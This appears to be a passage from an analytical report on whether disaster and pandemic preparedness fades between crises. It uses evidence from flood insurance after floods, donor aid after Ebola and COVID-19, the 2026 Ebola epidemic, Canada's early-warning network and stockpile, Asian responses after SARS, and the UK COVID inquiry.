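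All this concerns the incentives of elected politicians, but a programme they have little reason to expand may still keep its funding through the budgeting habits that Jones and Baumgartner described.

### Households after a flood

Insurance records show more clearly how quickly concern fades. Americans buy flood insurance separately from ordinary home insurance and renew it every year. The federal government sets the price, which does not rise after a flood, and publishes maps of the risk to each property. A homeowner therefore learns very little from another flood that the maps and past records did not already show. If people rush to buy insurance after a flood, it is probably because the danger feels more real.

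Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance in communities across the country after large floods between 1990 and 2007. The number of policies per person rose 8% in the year of a flood and was 9% above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from that level. Nobody can predict which year a flood will hit a particular town, so he could treat the timing as random. This gives him a stronger claim about cause than Healy and Malhotra have, because presidents can choose where to send money.

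When a second flood hit the same community, households' insurance rose and fell as it had after the first, rather than settling at a higher level. Costly floods had no more effect than less costly ones. Insurance also rose in communities that had escaped the flood but shared a television market with flooded ones. This increase was about a third as large and lasted six years. It was just as large when the flooded places had a very different history of flooding, which suggests that people were responding to the news without working out what it meant for their own risk.

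Gallagher could not tell whether people forgot or newcomers who had never seen a flood replaced those who had. Insurance coverage fell faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests newcomers were the reason, but counties with high migration showed no clear difference. An agency can also lose its knowledge in either way, and reminding current staff would not help if most of those who had the knowledge had left.

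Some of the decline may have been reasonable, because most homeowners pay 30% to 40% more than the government's own estimate of their expected losses. Gallagher still thought automatic renewal or multi-year contracts would probably leave homeowners better off by keeping insurance at the level it reaches just after a flood. His evidence is less informative about public bodies, which have staff, legal duties and other people depending on them. Testing how well these features hold off a decline would require studying how long agencies survive.

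### Near misses

People may also relax after near misses, events during a lull that could have been disasters but were not. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports two experiments on this. In the first, people who received information about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance than people who did not, both among the general public and among people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate from a hurricane, and near misses had a strong effect even when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. People seemed to take having escaped disaster by luck as a sign of resilience.

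Because the researchers controlled the information, they can be fairly confident that it changed the decisions. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and participants made them as private individuals. A regulator's staff may have a duty to investigate a near miss and record how close it came, which could matter a good deal because the effect depends on how people interpret the event. In a later paper, the same three researchers found that people underestimate later dangers when they interpret near misses as "disasters that did not occur" (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). People who see the same event as a disaster that almost happened may become more careful.

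Evidence from real storms is mixed. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019, as Dorian approached, and 255 of them again several months after it missed the state. They were less worried about flooding the second time. But almost anyone would be less worried once a hurricane had gone, and without a survey from before Dorian threatened Florida, there is no way to know whether the near miss left people less worried than usual.

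Robin Dillon-Merrill, one of the three experimenters, describes an older study of actual behaviour, in which Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter examined evacuation in South Carolina in 1996. Some residents had left their homes before Hurricane Bertha, which then missed the state. Dow and Cutter wanted to know whether people would ignore the warnings when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. They found no such "cry wolf" effect, and the needless evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

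## Money for pandemic preparedness after Ebola and COVID-19

After the West African Ebola epidemic, international donors relaxed faster than flooded American households had. Within two years, they had cut their spending on epidemic preparedness to half its peak. That was still more than they spent before the epidemic, so the same records can support a story of neglect or of a ratchet, in which spending falls after a crisis but stays above its earlier level.

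### What donors spent after Ebola

The study behind the decline described earlier, which its researchers summarised for Brookings, covered "global functions", their term for health activities that benefit many countries at once, such as developing vaccines for neglected diseases, controlling epidemics that cross borders and setting international priorities. The researchers used a database of aid projects kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They searched some 84,000 health projects from 2013, 2015 and 2017 for keywords, then checked about 21,000 by hand to see which mainly served a global function. They added research spending from a separate survey.

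| Donor funding (billions of 2017 dollars) | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All health funding | 25.7 | 25.5 | 29.0 |
| Global functions | 5.9 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Global functions as a share of all health funding | 23% | 29% | 24% |
| Epidemic preparedness and response (part of global functions) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Further epidemic money recorded as humanitarian aid | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

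Measured in dollars, most of the increase in donor funding for global functions seems to have lasted. This funding fell by only 4% from 2015 to 2017, when it was still 19% higher than in 2013. Its share of health funding rose by six percentage points and then fell by five, but it fell mainly because donors had increased their other health spending. If total health funding had stayed at its 2015 level, the share in 2017 would have been about 27%.

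However, the total for global functions is a poor guide to preparedness, because most of it goes to research and long-running work such as polio eradication, which Ebola hardly affected. Funding for epidemic preparedness and response rose fivefold and then halved, but in 2017 was still more than twice its 2013 level. Funding recorded as humanitarian aid rose and fell even more steeply.

Much of the 2015 money paid for fighting Ebola in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and donors had no reason to go on paying for treatment centres once the epidemic was over. The study put this emergency spending in the same category as money for lasting capacity, such as laboratories and trained staff, so it cannot show neglect. Three years of data are also too few to show whether spending had settled at a new, higher level by 2017 or was still falling.

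### Thirty-two years of preparedness aid

Researchers at the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) estimated in Think Global Health that donors gave $6.5 billion for pandemic preparedness in poorer countries between 1990 and 2021. That is about $200 million a year, and less than 1% of health aid.

*Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* estimates preparedness funding by searching project descriptions for terms such as "epidemic alert", "outbreak response" and "pandemic planning". The estimate includes help with national response plans, training for laboratory staff, protective equipment and extra staff for emergencies. The paper counts the COVID-19 response separately. The method misses any project whose description lacks the right words, so it would leave out a general grant to a country's hospitals even if the grant paid for the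 laboratory that later detected an outbreak. The estimate also excludes what governments spend on their own preparedness.

In 2020 and 2021, donors gave $1.8 billion for preparedness and $37.8 billion for the health response to COVID-19, about 21 times as much. If the $6.5 billion in preparedness aid over 32 years includes that $1.8 billion, more than a quarter of the total came in the last two years, and the average for the other thirty was below $160 million a year. In 2021, an expert panel convened by the G20 group of large economies recommended that donors provide an extra $15 billion a year for preparedness. The $1.8 billion given over two years was 12% of the increase recommended for a single year.

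Poor countries are the most exposed when donors lose interest. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) estimated that in 2022 high-income countries spent $122 per person on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response, compared with $3.50 in low-income countries. Outside donors paid for 78% of the spending in low-income countries.

### What became of the new institutions

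Each scare also produced new institutions, and most of them still exist.

| Institution or agreement | Origin | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's emergencies programme | After Ebola | Still operating |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | 2017 | Still funding vaccine development |
| WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies | After Ebola | Still operating |
| World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility | After Ebola | Closed |
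| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | 2018 | Mandate ends in 2026 |
| Pandemic Fund | 2022 | $1.2 billion granted in three rounds |
| Amended International Health Regulations | After COVID-19 | In force since September 2025 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Adopted May 2025 | Governments were still negotiating an annex in September 2026 |

The World Bank's facility was designed to get money quickly to poor countries in an epidemic, and it was partly an insurance scheme. Investors bought bonds and lost their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The facility paid out for COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, when the disease had already spread around the world, and the World Bank did not renew it. Its closure is weak evidence of neglect, because the scheme had drawn heavy criticism for paying too late.

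WHO's contingency fund is simpler, and lets WHO spend money before donors respond to an appeal. WHO has kept this ability. ACIPC (2026), an Australasian college for infection control, reported that WHO released $3.9 million in emergency funding early in the 2026 Ebola epidemic. That is a small sum, and WHO's preparedness work has often been short of money too. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* cites earlier research that estimated a shortfall of $225 million a year in WHO's epidemic prevention and control work. This fits Downs's prediction that agencies founded in a burst of enthusiasm will persist with too little money.

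The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, came out of the G20 panel's 2021 recommendations. It makes grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and training in poorer countries. The panel wanted a fund that would raise $10 billion a year. By February 2026, the fund's grants totalled just over $1.2 billion, according to WHO. WHO said the grants had "helped catalyse" another $11 billion from other sources, but governments and development banks would probably have spent some of that anyway. The G20 panel wrote in 2025 that the fund was underfunded and working below its intended scale, and that no equivalent fund existed for responding to a pandemic once it had begun.

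Governments had more success with law than with money. They amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and handling outbreaks, and in May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement. However, governments cannot sign the agreement until they settle an annex on sharing samples of dangerous microbes and the benefits of research on them, including vaccines. WHO's members tried to finish the annex before their annual assembly in May 2026 but missed that date. Cullinan (2026) reported in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was still calling progress "slow" after an eighth round of talks in September. She also reported that the draft declaration for a United Nations meeting on pandemics, due on 25 September, contained few practical plans.

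The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) is the clearest case of an institution ending before its work is finished. WHO and the World Bank created it to report independently on whether the world was ready for the next emergency. GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (May 2026) concluded that a decade of investment had not kept pace with rising risk. Mpox vaccines, for example, reached poorer affected countries almost two years after the outbreak began, while COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months. With its own mandate ending, the board asked governments to set up a permanent monitoring body.

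### The aid cuts: fading attention or politics

The GPMB also noted that development assistance was falling to levels not seen since 2009. For health in particular, IHME's *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025) put aid at a peak of $80.3 billion in 2021, $49.6 billion in 2024 and, on a preliminary estimate, $39.1 billion in 2025, the lowest in more than 15 years. OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) pointed to a level 63% below a 2022 peak, with cuts planned until at least 2028. Both describe a fall that has reversed well over a decade of growth.

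About three-quarters of the fall in aid for health from 2021 to 2025 had happened by 2024, as the pandemic receded and donors stopped paying for the emergency. After inflation, aid in 2024 was roughly back at its 2019 level of $43.1 billion (in 2021 dollars). A panic-neglect cycle would produce that pattern, but so would a sensible decision to stop buying COVID-19 vaccines. Either way, the pandemic seems to have produced no lasting increase in aid for health as a whole.

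The 2025 fall was different because it took health aid well below its old level in a single year. The United States cut its health aid by an estimated 67%, or more than $9 billion, which was most of the $10.5 billion drop worldwide. IHME estimated cuts of 39% by the United Kingdom, 33% by France and 12% by Germany. According to Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts*, the OECD found that total aid for all purposes fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the steepest one-year fall on record, and that five donors accounted for nearly 96% of the drop.

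These cuts appear to reflect politics rather than fading memories of COVID-19. Forgetting should be gradual and affect most donors, but Japan, Australia and South Korea slightly increased their health aid in the same year, while Canada's stayed level. If donors had only lost interest in pandemics, they would have had no reason to cut aid for HIV or children's health at the same time. Governments also gave other reasons. IHME cited the need for more defence spending after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the cost of resettling migrants and, in France, domestic doubts about whether the aid worked. The Barcelona research institute ISGlobal (2026) called the retreat a "fundamental pivot" in international relations and spending priorities rather than a fiscal correction.

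But these explanations overlap. In Downs's terms, the war in Ukraine was the next issue to catch European governments' attention, and preparedness has few defenders when a finance minister has to find money for weapons. The G20 panel tried to use this shift by urging governments to pay for disease surveillance and protection against biological attack out of their growing security budgets.

The American withdrawal from WHO fits neither explanation well. President Trump announced it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and gave WHO's handling of COVID-19 as one of his reasons. He remembered the pandemic and was still angry about it. The GPMB found more broadly that Ebola and COVID-19 had both damaged trust in government, and that the political divisions had outlasted the emergencies. Theories of the panic-neglect cycle mostly assume that a scare builds support for protection, but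 COVID-19 also created opponents of the institutions meant to provide it, and their influence grew after the emergency ended.

It is difficult to say how much each cause damaged preparedness. Preparedness has received about 1% of health aid, so donors could have protected or abolished that funding without visibly changing total health aid. The best evidence that attention itself had faded is the slow talks on the annex, the thin draft declaration and the Pandemic Fund's shortfall. The shortfall is the strongest of the three because the fund had begun to miss its target before the cuts of 2025, though donors may have thought the target unrealistic from the start.

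Some funding held steady because donors had committed it in advance. World Bank funding barely changed in 2025, which IHME attributed to longstanding commitments and the repayment of old loans. Canada was in the middle of a ten-year pledge to women's and girls' health.

### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

In May 2026 Ebola returned on a scale not seen since the West African epidemic. WHO first heard on 5 May of an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO Africa, 2026). On 15 May a laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa, identified Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, and the government declared an outbreak the same day. By then the virus had probably been spreading for some time. An early count included more than 900 suspected cases but only 101 confirmed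 cases.

WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths. The next day, WHO's director-general decided that the epidemic was still an international emergency. According to WAM's *Ebola death toll reaches 6,162 in DR Congo, cases exceed 12,000* (2026), the Congolese government had confirmed 12,484 cases by 1 December. The country's previous largest outbreak, in 2018–2020, had 3,317 cases, according to WHO (2026).

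Money for the response came late. In early June, officials had secured about 35% of the estimated $115 million cost, according to Nigerian NewsDirect (2026). WHO said the gap was already affecting contact tracing, laboratories, treatment centres and surveillance at the border with Uganda. In November, WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention asked for $1.576 billion for the next six months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the June estimate because it also covered preparedness across the continent, but it was more than the Pandemic Fund had granted in its first three rounds.

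According to a joint statement by the United Nations and its partners, published in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the number of laboratories able to diagnose Ebola grew from two to more than two dozen, and there were close to 2,000 treatment beds. But 400 to 500 people a week were still falling ill, and late payment of health workers was slowing the response. This expansion follows the burst pattern from the earlier arithmetic.

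Neglect and the aid cuts do not explain the whole epidemic. WHO described insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response, and in November fighting trapped some health workers in a hospital's maternity ward for more than 24 hours. The 2018–2020 outbreak also struck a conflict zone in eastern Congo but stayed much smaller. Responders then had more international money and a vaccine. Since both had changed by 2026, the comparison cannot show how much difference the money made.

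When the Bundibugyo species of Ebola broke out in 2026, there was no approved vaccine or treatment for it, although scientists had known of it since 2007. The lack of a vaccine was partly because funding follows scares. After the West African epidemic, funders and companies completed a vaccine against the Zaire species, which had caused that epidemic. Another reason is that Bundibugyo had caused just two small outbreaks, which gave companies little market and researchers few chances to test a vaccine. The 2026 virus belongs to a different species from the one that struck West Africa, so The National (2026) cannot be right that the epidemic arose because inattention since 2014 let the virus mutate.

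WHO cited Ebola as a success three months before the alert from Mongbwalu. In its February statement, it said that vaccines and tests had "transformed" the disease and that national institutions had contained recent outbreaks in a fraction of the time. This was a fair description of those outbreaks, but much of the improvement depended on tools made for only one species of the virus.

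## What pandemic inquiries found about capacity built after SARS

Aid records cannot show how well a country maintains its own defences between outbreaks. The aftermath of SARS is better evidence of this. In 2002 and 2003 a previously unknown coronavirus infected about 8,000 people, most of them in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and Canada, and then disappeared. Governments responded by creating agencies, passing laws and building stockpiles. When a related virus caused COVID-19 about sixteen years later, auditors and inquiries could check how much of this remained. South Korea had almost no SARS cases, but it had a similar scare in 2015, when a traveller brought MERS home from the Middle East and 186 people caught it.

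| Place | Deaths from SARS or MERS | COVID-19 deaths by end of 2020 (official count) | COVID-19 deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 37 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Singapore | 33 | 29 | 5 |
| South Korea | 38 | about 900 | 18 |
| Hong Kong | 299 | about 150 | 20 |
| Canada | 44 | about 15,600 | 410 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | about 73,500 | 1,100 |

Differences in how countries counted COVID-19 deaths are too small to explain gaps this wide. Canada's result is hard to explain because it had a serious SARS outbreak and still fared far worse than the Asian governments that had also had one.

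### Canada's early-warning network

The Canadian government founded its Public Health Agency in 2004, the year after SARS. The agency took over the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which Health Canada and WHO had begun as a prototype in 1997. Officials launched a multilingual version of the network in 2004 and hired ten analysts over the next four years. Its software collects about 7,000 news articles a day and filters out half. Analysts who together cover nine languages read the rest, and they can email an alert to subscribers around the world if a report looks serious.

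The agency never gave the network its own budget, so its managers had to estimate past spending for the *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021).

| Fiscal year | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Estimated spending (millions of Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 15.1 | 2.3 |
| 2010–11 | 16.4 | 3.1 |
| 2012–13 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| 2015–16 | 12.8 | 4.1 |
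| 2017–18 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| 2019–20 | 10.9 | 2.8 |

Staff numbers fell by a third between 2010–11 and 2019–20. Spending in 2019–20 was about the same as ten years earlier after inflation, so budget totals alone would not have shown the decline. Much of the money went on a news subscription, computer hosting and temporary help. The agency separately spent $7.9 million on new software, partly because a private company had acquired the old system, which made changes to it slow and expensive.

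The GPHIN Independent Review Panel found other losses that would not appear in a budget. The agency phased out the network's technical adviser position in 2017, and the chief health surveillance officer position had been vacant since that year. The agency had also stopped keeping a medical officer on call to assess new threats. Managers overseeing the network changed often, and some could not explain what alerts were for.

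The Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021) reports that the network issued between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018, but only one in 2019 and one in 2020. The auditor linked the drop to a new rule, which it dated to 2018, that senior managers must approve each alert. The review panel dated the change to early 2019, which fits the figures better, since the number of alerts in 2018 was still normal. Some senior officials had worried that foreign readers would mistake an alert for the Canadian government's official position, but they gave analysts no written instructions on how to get approval.

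The staff shrank by about 4% a year, but the alerts nearly stopped within months. A change in who had to approve them was enough to cause this, and it saved the agency almost nothing. The earlier calculation, which assumes that capacity shrinks by a fixed share each year, therefore does not describe this loss.

It probably did little harm in December 2019. A GPHIN analyst noticed the first reports of pneumonia in Wuhan at 10:30 p.m. on 30 December, and Canadian officials received the news in the network's daily report the next morning. Two other monitoring services found the reports on the same day. The panel saw no evidence that GPHIN could have found them sooner. Foreign subscribers received no alert, but agency officials told the auditor that other sources had already spread the news.

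The agency did worse at the next step, assessing how dangerous the virus was. It made five rapid risk assessments between January and mid-March 2020, and the first four rated the virus's impact as low. The Auditor General of Canada found that staff were using a method still being tested, which described the risk at one moment and could not forecast a pandemic. The agency's own guidance called for a forecast. When the agency raised the rating to high on 16 March, Canada had 401 confirmed cases. In 2008, after an earlier audit, officials had promised a risk assessment framework by 2009. The review panel found that the agency's arrangements for assessing risk had instead weakened over time, as reorganisations left it unclear who was responsible.

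### Canada's plans and masks

Canada's problems with sharing infectious disease data were older than SARS, and the outbreak did not lead officials to finish negotiating a solution. In 1999, 2002 and 2008, federal auditors urged health officials to reach a data-sharing agreement with the provinces. By 2016 an agreement covered the whole country, but officials had still not finished the annexes specifying which facts about a case the provinces should report. Between February and June 2020, only 4% of COVID-19 cases were reported to the Public Health Agency of Canada within the 24 hours it had requested.

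Officials also did not keep their plans up to date. They were supposed to review the main strategic plan every two years but had not done so since 2016, and they had last updated the emergency response plan in 2013. They completed a joint plan with the provinces in 2017 and scheduled a large exercise for 2020 to test it, but COVID-19 arrived first. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks* (2019), Julie Gerberding, then an executive at the drug company Merck, said that exercises need money and that there is usually none for them between outbreaks. Still, the joint plan proved useful. Officials activated it on 15 January 2020, twelve days before Canada confirmed its first case, and a committee called for in the plan coordinated the response.

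Canada's emergency stockpile was less useful. It was set up in the 1950s with the Cold War in mind, and by 2020 it was meant to help provinces that ran short of supplies. Internal auditors found serious faults in its management in 2010, and found in 2013 that the Public Health Agency of Canada had not fully fixed them. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices* (2021), the agency had no method for deciding how much protective equipment it needed, bought what its budget allowed, and did not track the expiry dates of some items. In January 2020 staff drafted a proposal for a single inventory system, but officials put it on hold for lack of money.

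Health Canada (2021) told Parliament that the Public Health Agency of Canada threw away about two million masks in 2019, when it closed a warehouse in Regina. The agency had bought them in 2009, the year of the H1N1 influenza pandemic, and the manufacturer recommended using them within five years, so they had been out of date since about 2014. A later table from the agency gives different totals, with about 4.5 million N95 masks (which filter out fine particles) discarded in 2018 and 840,000 in 2019. In both answers, officials explained that the agency disposes of equipment once it has passed the manufacturer's recommended limit.

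On the later figures, replacing the N95 masks as they expired would have meant buying about 1.1 million a year. At a dollar each, which is a guess at the price before the pandemic, they would have cost less than half as much per year as GPHIN. The federal government spent more than $7 billion on protective equipment and medical devices in 2020. A few million masks would not have saved much of that money, since they would probably have lasted hospitals only weeks, but in those weeks every country was trying to buy masks at once.

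According to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), the government released a management plan for the stockpile in July 2024 and has leased and refitted a modern warehouse. The plan came fourteen months after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over, close to the one-year deadline the agency had accepted. Officials had also produced a stockpile policy within two years of the 2010 audit, but they never updated it.

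### What four Asian governments kept

Taiwan faced the same problem of ageing masks and solved it by selling them. *Stockpile Model of Personal Protective Equipment in Taiwan* (Chen et al., 2017) describes a system in which the central government, local governments and hospitals all hold minimum stocks. Since 2011 the central government has regularly sold its oldest equipment to hospitals and local health departments, which use it in their ordinary work, and replaced it with new supplies. This keeps the stock fresh and recovers part of the cost, without officials having to persuade anyone each year that a pandemic is likely.

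Taiwan's command centre also stayed in use. After SARS, legislators gave the government power to open a centre that could direct other ministries in an epidemic. Officials opened it for H1N1 influenza in 2009, for a strain of bird flu in 2013 and for Zika in 2016. When they opened it for COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, the ministries had already worked with it on real diseases.

Singapore also kept its epidemic capacity in everyday use. It replaced its infectious disease hospital with a 330-bed centre that opened in 2019 and treats patients with tuberculosis, HIV and dengue between epidemics. It also signed up private family doctors to treat respiratory illness at subsidised prices in an emergency. The government called on these clinics for influenza in 2009 and again in 2013, when smoke from Indonesian forest fires covered the city.

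Hong Kong depended more on law and on public memory. It founded a Centre for Health Protection in 2004, which ran drills with hospitals and other departments, and passed a new law on quarantine and disease control in 2008. Residents remembered the 299 deaths from SARS, and they acted before officials told them to. Benjamin Cowling and colleagues (2020) surveyed the city early in the pandemic and found that about three-quarters of respondents wore masks in public in late January and nearly all did by mid-February.

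South Korea founded a disease control agency in 2004, after SARS, but the agency handled MERS badly in 2015. The virus spread through hospitals whose names the government at first kept secret. Legislators then gave investigators the power to trace contacts through phone and bank card records, and created a fast procedure for approving new diagnostic tests in an emergency. The government also raised the agency's rank. In December 2019 the agency rehearsed a scenario in which a family caught an unknown pneumonia in China. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, officials asked companies to develop COVID-19 tests, and approved the first a week later.

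South Korea's agency failed in 2015 after an eleven-year lull and succeeded in 2020 after a lull of less than five years. Its success may therefore reflect how recent its last scare was more than how to preserve capacity. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore are better evidence of how to preserve capacity because more than sixteen years had passed since SARS, although each had minor scares in between.

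None of the four was fully prepared. In 2020 COVID-19 spread through Singapore's crowded dormitories for migrant workers, who accounted for more than 90% of the country's infections that year. In early 2022 the Omicron variant killed more than 9,000 people in Hong Kong within a few months, because most residents over 80 had not been vaccinated. SARS had ended without a vaccine, so Hong Kong's officials had learned from it about isolation and masks but not about persuading old people to get vaccinated.

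### China's reporting system

Of the places SARS struck, China built the most ambitious system to catch the next outbreak, and the system failed for reasons other than money. Local officials had concealed SARS cases from Beijing, so in 2004 the government started an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national disease control centre, without going through city and provincial officials. The government also told doctors to report pneumonia they could not explain.

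In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan saw cases of unexplained pneumonia and told local health officials, but nobody reported them through the national system. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local officials who did not want to pass on bad news. By most accounts, the national centre's director learned of the outbreak on 30 December, from notices that had leaked online. A doctor can report a case of plague routinely, but calling a cluster of patients unexplained is a judgement that a superior can question. China had changed how reports were sent, but local officials still had the same reasons to hold them back. In both Wuhan and Ottawa, the people monitoring for outbreaks had noticed something, or could have, and the weakness was in who could pass on a warning.

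Another reform from the same period partly made up for China's failure. Before SARS, WHO could act only on reports from governments. The revised International Health Regulations of 2005 let it ask a government to explain unofficial reports. The GPHIN Independent Review Panel thought the Canadian network's work during SARS contributed to the change. WHO saw the news from Wuhan on 31 December and asked China about it the next day.

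WHO then lost time too. Its director-general asked an independent panel, led by the former heads of government Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, to review the international response. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021) concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020, when WHO's emergency committee first met. WHO did not declare the emergency until 30 January, a delay that Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* called the loss of a critical week. The binding rules were still in place after the lull, but officials had to decide to use them.

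### Vaccines for a disease that had gone

Scientists began work on SARS vaccines in 2003, and by 2005 Sinovac in China and the National Institutes of Health in the United States had each tested one for safety in at most a few dozen volunteers. Nobody could test whether the vaccines worked, because no one was catching SARS. Funders lost interest. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher in Texas, told the United States Congress in March 2020 that his team had manufactured a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not raise the money to test it in people.

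Hotez thought his SARS vaccine might have given some protection against COVID-19, or at least a head start. Nobody can check this now, and the two viruses differ enough that he could have been wrong. Funders also had a reasonable case for waiting, since a SARS vaccine would have had no customers in 2016. But a safety trial costs far less than bringing a vaccine to market, and its results would have been useful against related viruses.

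Some coronavirus research continued after SARS. MERS renewed interest, and by 2017 American scientists had worked out how to hold the MERS virus's spike protein, the part that vaccines target, in the shape that best provokes immunity. Moderna and Pfizer used the technique in their COVID-19 vaccines, and Moderna injected its first volunteer just over nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome. Basic research survived because universities and the National Institutes of Health could fund it from their ordinary budgets, whereas developing a finished vaccine required someone to believe it would sell.

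### The United Kingdom prepared for influenza

The United Kingdom had only a handful of SARS cases and no deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first findings in its *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024). The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, said that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). Officials had planned for influenza, which spreads so quickly that they expected to limit the damage, not stop it. According to a summary by barristers at Serjeants' Inn, *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024), she also found the institutions too complex and the assessment of risks seriously flawed.

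Officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in 2016, when Exercise Alice simulated MERS arriving in England. One of the resulting actions was to study how South Korea had dealt with the disease. A larger influenza exercise the same year, Cygnus, identified 22 lessons. The National Audit Office's 2021 report on the government's preparedness found that officials had fully acted on only eight of them by June 2020. The report also found that the Cabinet Office had assigned 56 of the 94 staff in its emergency planning unit to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. This is the displacement that Downs described, though in this case the government was moving its emergency planners from a hypothetical emergency to one it expected within months.

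Focusing on influenza is a different fault from letting a plan lapse, and more money would not have corrected it. Canada had the same bias despite SARS. Its national guidance was for influenza, and the exercise it postponed would have simulated an influenza pandemic. The 2009 influenza pandemic had probably drawn planners' attention away from SARS in both countries.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years and a single independent body, set up by law, responsible for preparedness. Hallett gave the country's four governments six months to respond. The government ran a national exercise called Pegasus in the autumn of 2025. An exercise every three years would help keep officials from forgetting, but Cygnus shows that they can rehearse a disaster and then do little about what they learn. That is presumably why Hallett also wanted a body that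 could keep asking them what they had done.

### The dispute over preparedness scores

All these accounts assume that preparedness saves lives. The strongest evidence against that is the cross-country study that Think Global Health cited, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Dieleman and colleagues, 2022). It compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021 and found that infections were linked more closely to trust than to the standard preparedness scores. A comparison of this kind cannot establish that the link is causal. If it is, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by about 40%.

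One reply is that crude comparisons make rich countries look worse than they were, because these countries score well on preparedness but also count their dead more carefully and have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) therefore compared countries by excess deaths, the number above what would be normal, and adjusted for age. They found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index, a widely used ranking, had fared better. This is a serious challenge, but several of the researchers had helped to produce the index, and Bollyky and Dieleman's group had also tried to correct for undercounting and age. The answer seems to depend on how researchers make the corrections, which suggests that any effect the scores capture is modest.

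Another reply is that the scores measure the wrong things, and Canada is good evidence of this. In 2018 outside assessors working with WHO gave Canada the highest possible mark for disease surveillance and called GPHIN the cornerstone of its early warning. By then the network had lost a quarter of its staff and its technical adviser, and within about a year it had almost stopped sending alerts. The Global Health Security Index, which is based on published information, ranked the United States first in 2019, the United Kingdom second and Singapore 24th. Such scores can reflect that a plan exists, but not whether anyone has practised it or a minister will use it. The ranking leaves out Taiwan and Hong Kong, two of the most useful cases.

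If this reply is right, the study by Bollyky and Dieleman's group is evidence against the scores and leaves open whether real capacity matters. But anyone can excuse a failed prediction by saying that the true quality went unmeasured, so those who make this argument should say in advance which signs of capacity they would accept. Vacant posts, expired stock, overdue plans and the date of the last exercise would all have been signs of trouble in Canada before 2020, and auditors had already recorded some of them.

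Trust in government also explains some Asian cases better than others. Hong Kong had few infections in 2020, even though confidence in officials was very low when COVID-19 arrived, after months of mass protests against the government in 2019. Residents seem to have relied on their own experience of SARS and trusted one another to wear masks. Singapore and Taiwan may have benefited from confidence in government, but that confidence could have come partly from their handling of earlier outbreaks.

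The comparison between places hit by SARS and the rest is weaker than it looks in the table of deaths. It is based on about half a dozen governments. Taiwan and Singapore are islands, Hong Kong controls its own border, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so all four could screen travellers far more easily than Canada, which has a long border with the United States. New Zealand had no serious SARS outbreak and scored poorly for preparedness, but it shut its borders early and recorded 25 deaths in 2020. Geography and a quick political decision can evidently achieve much of what the Asian governments achieved through their institutions.

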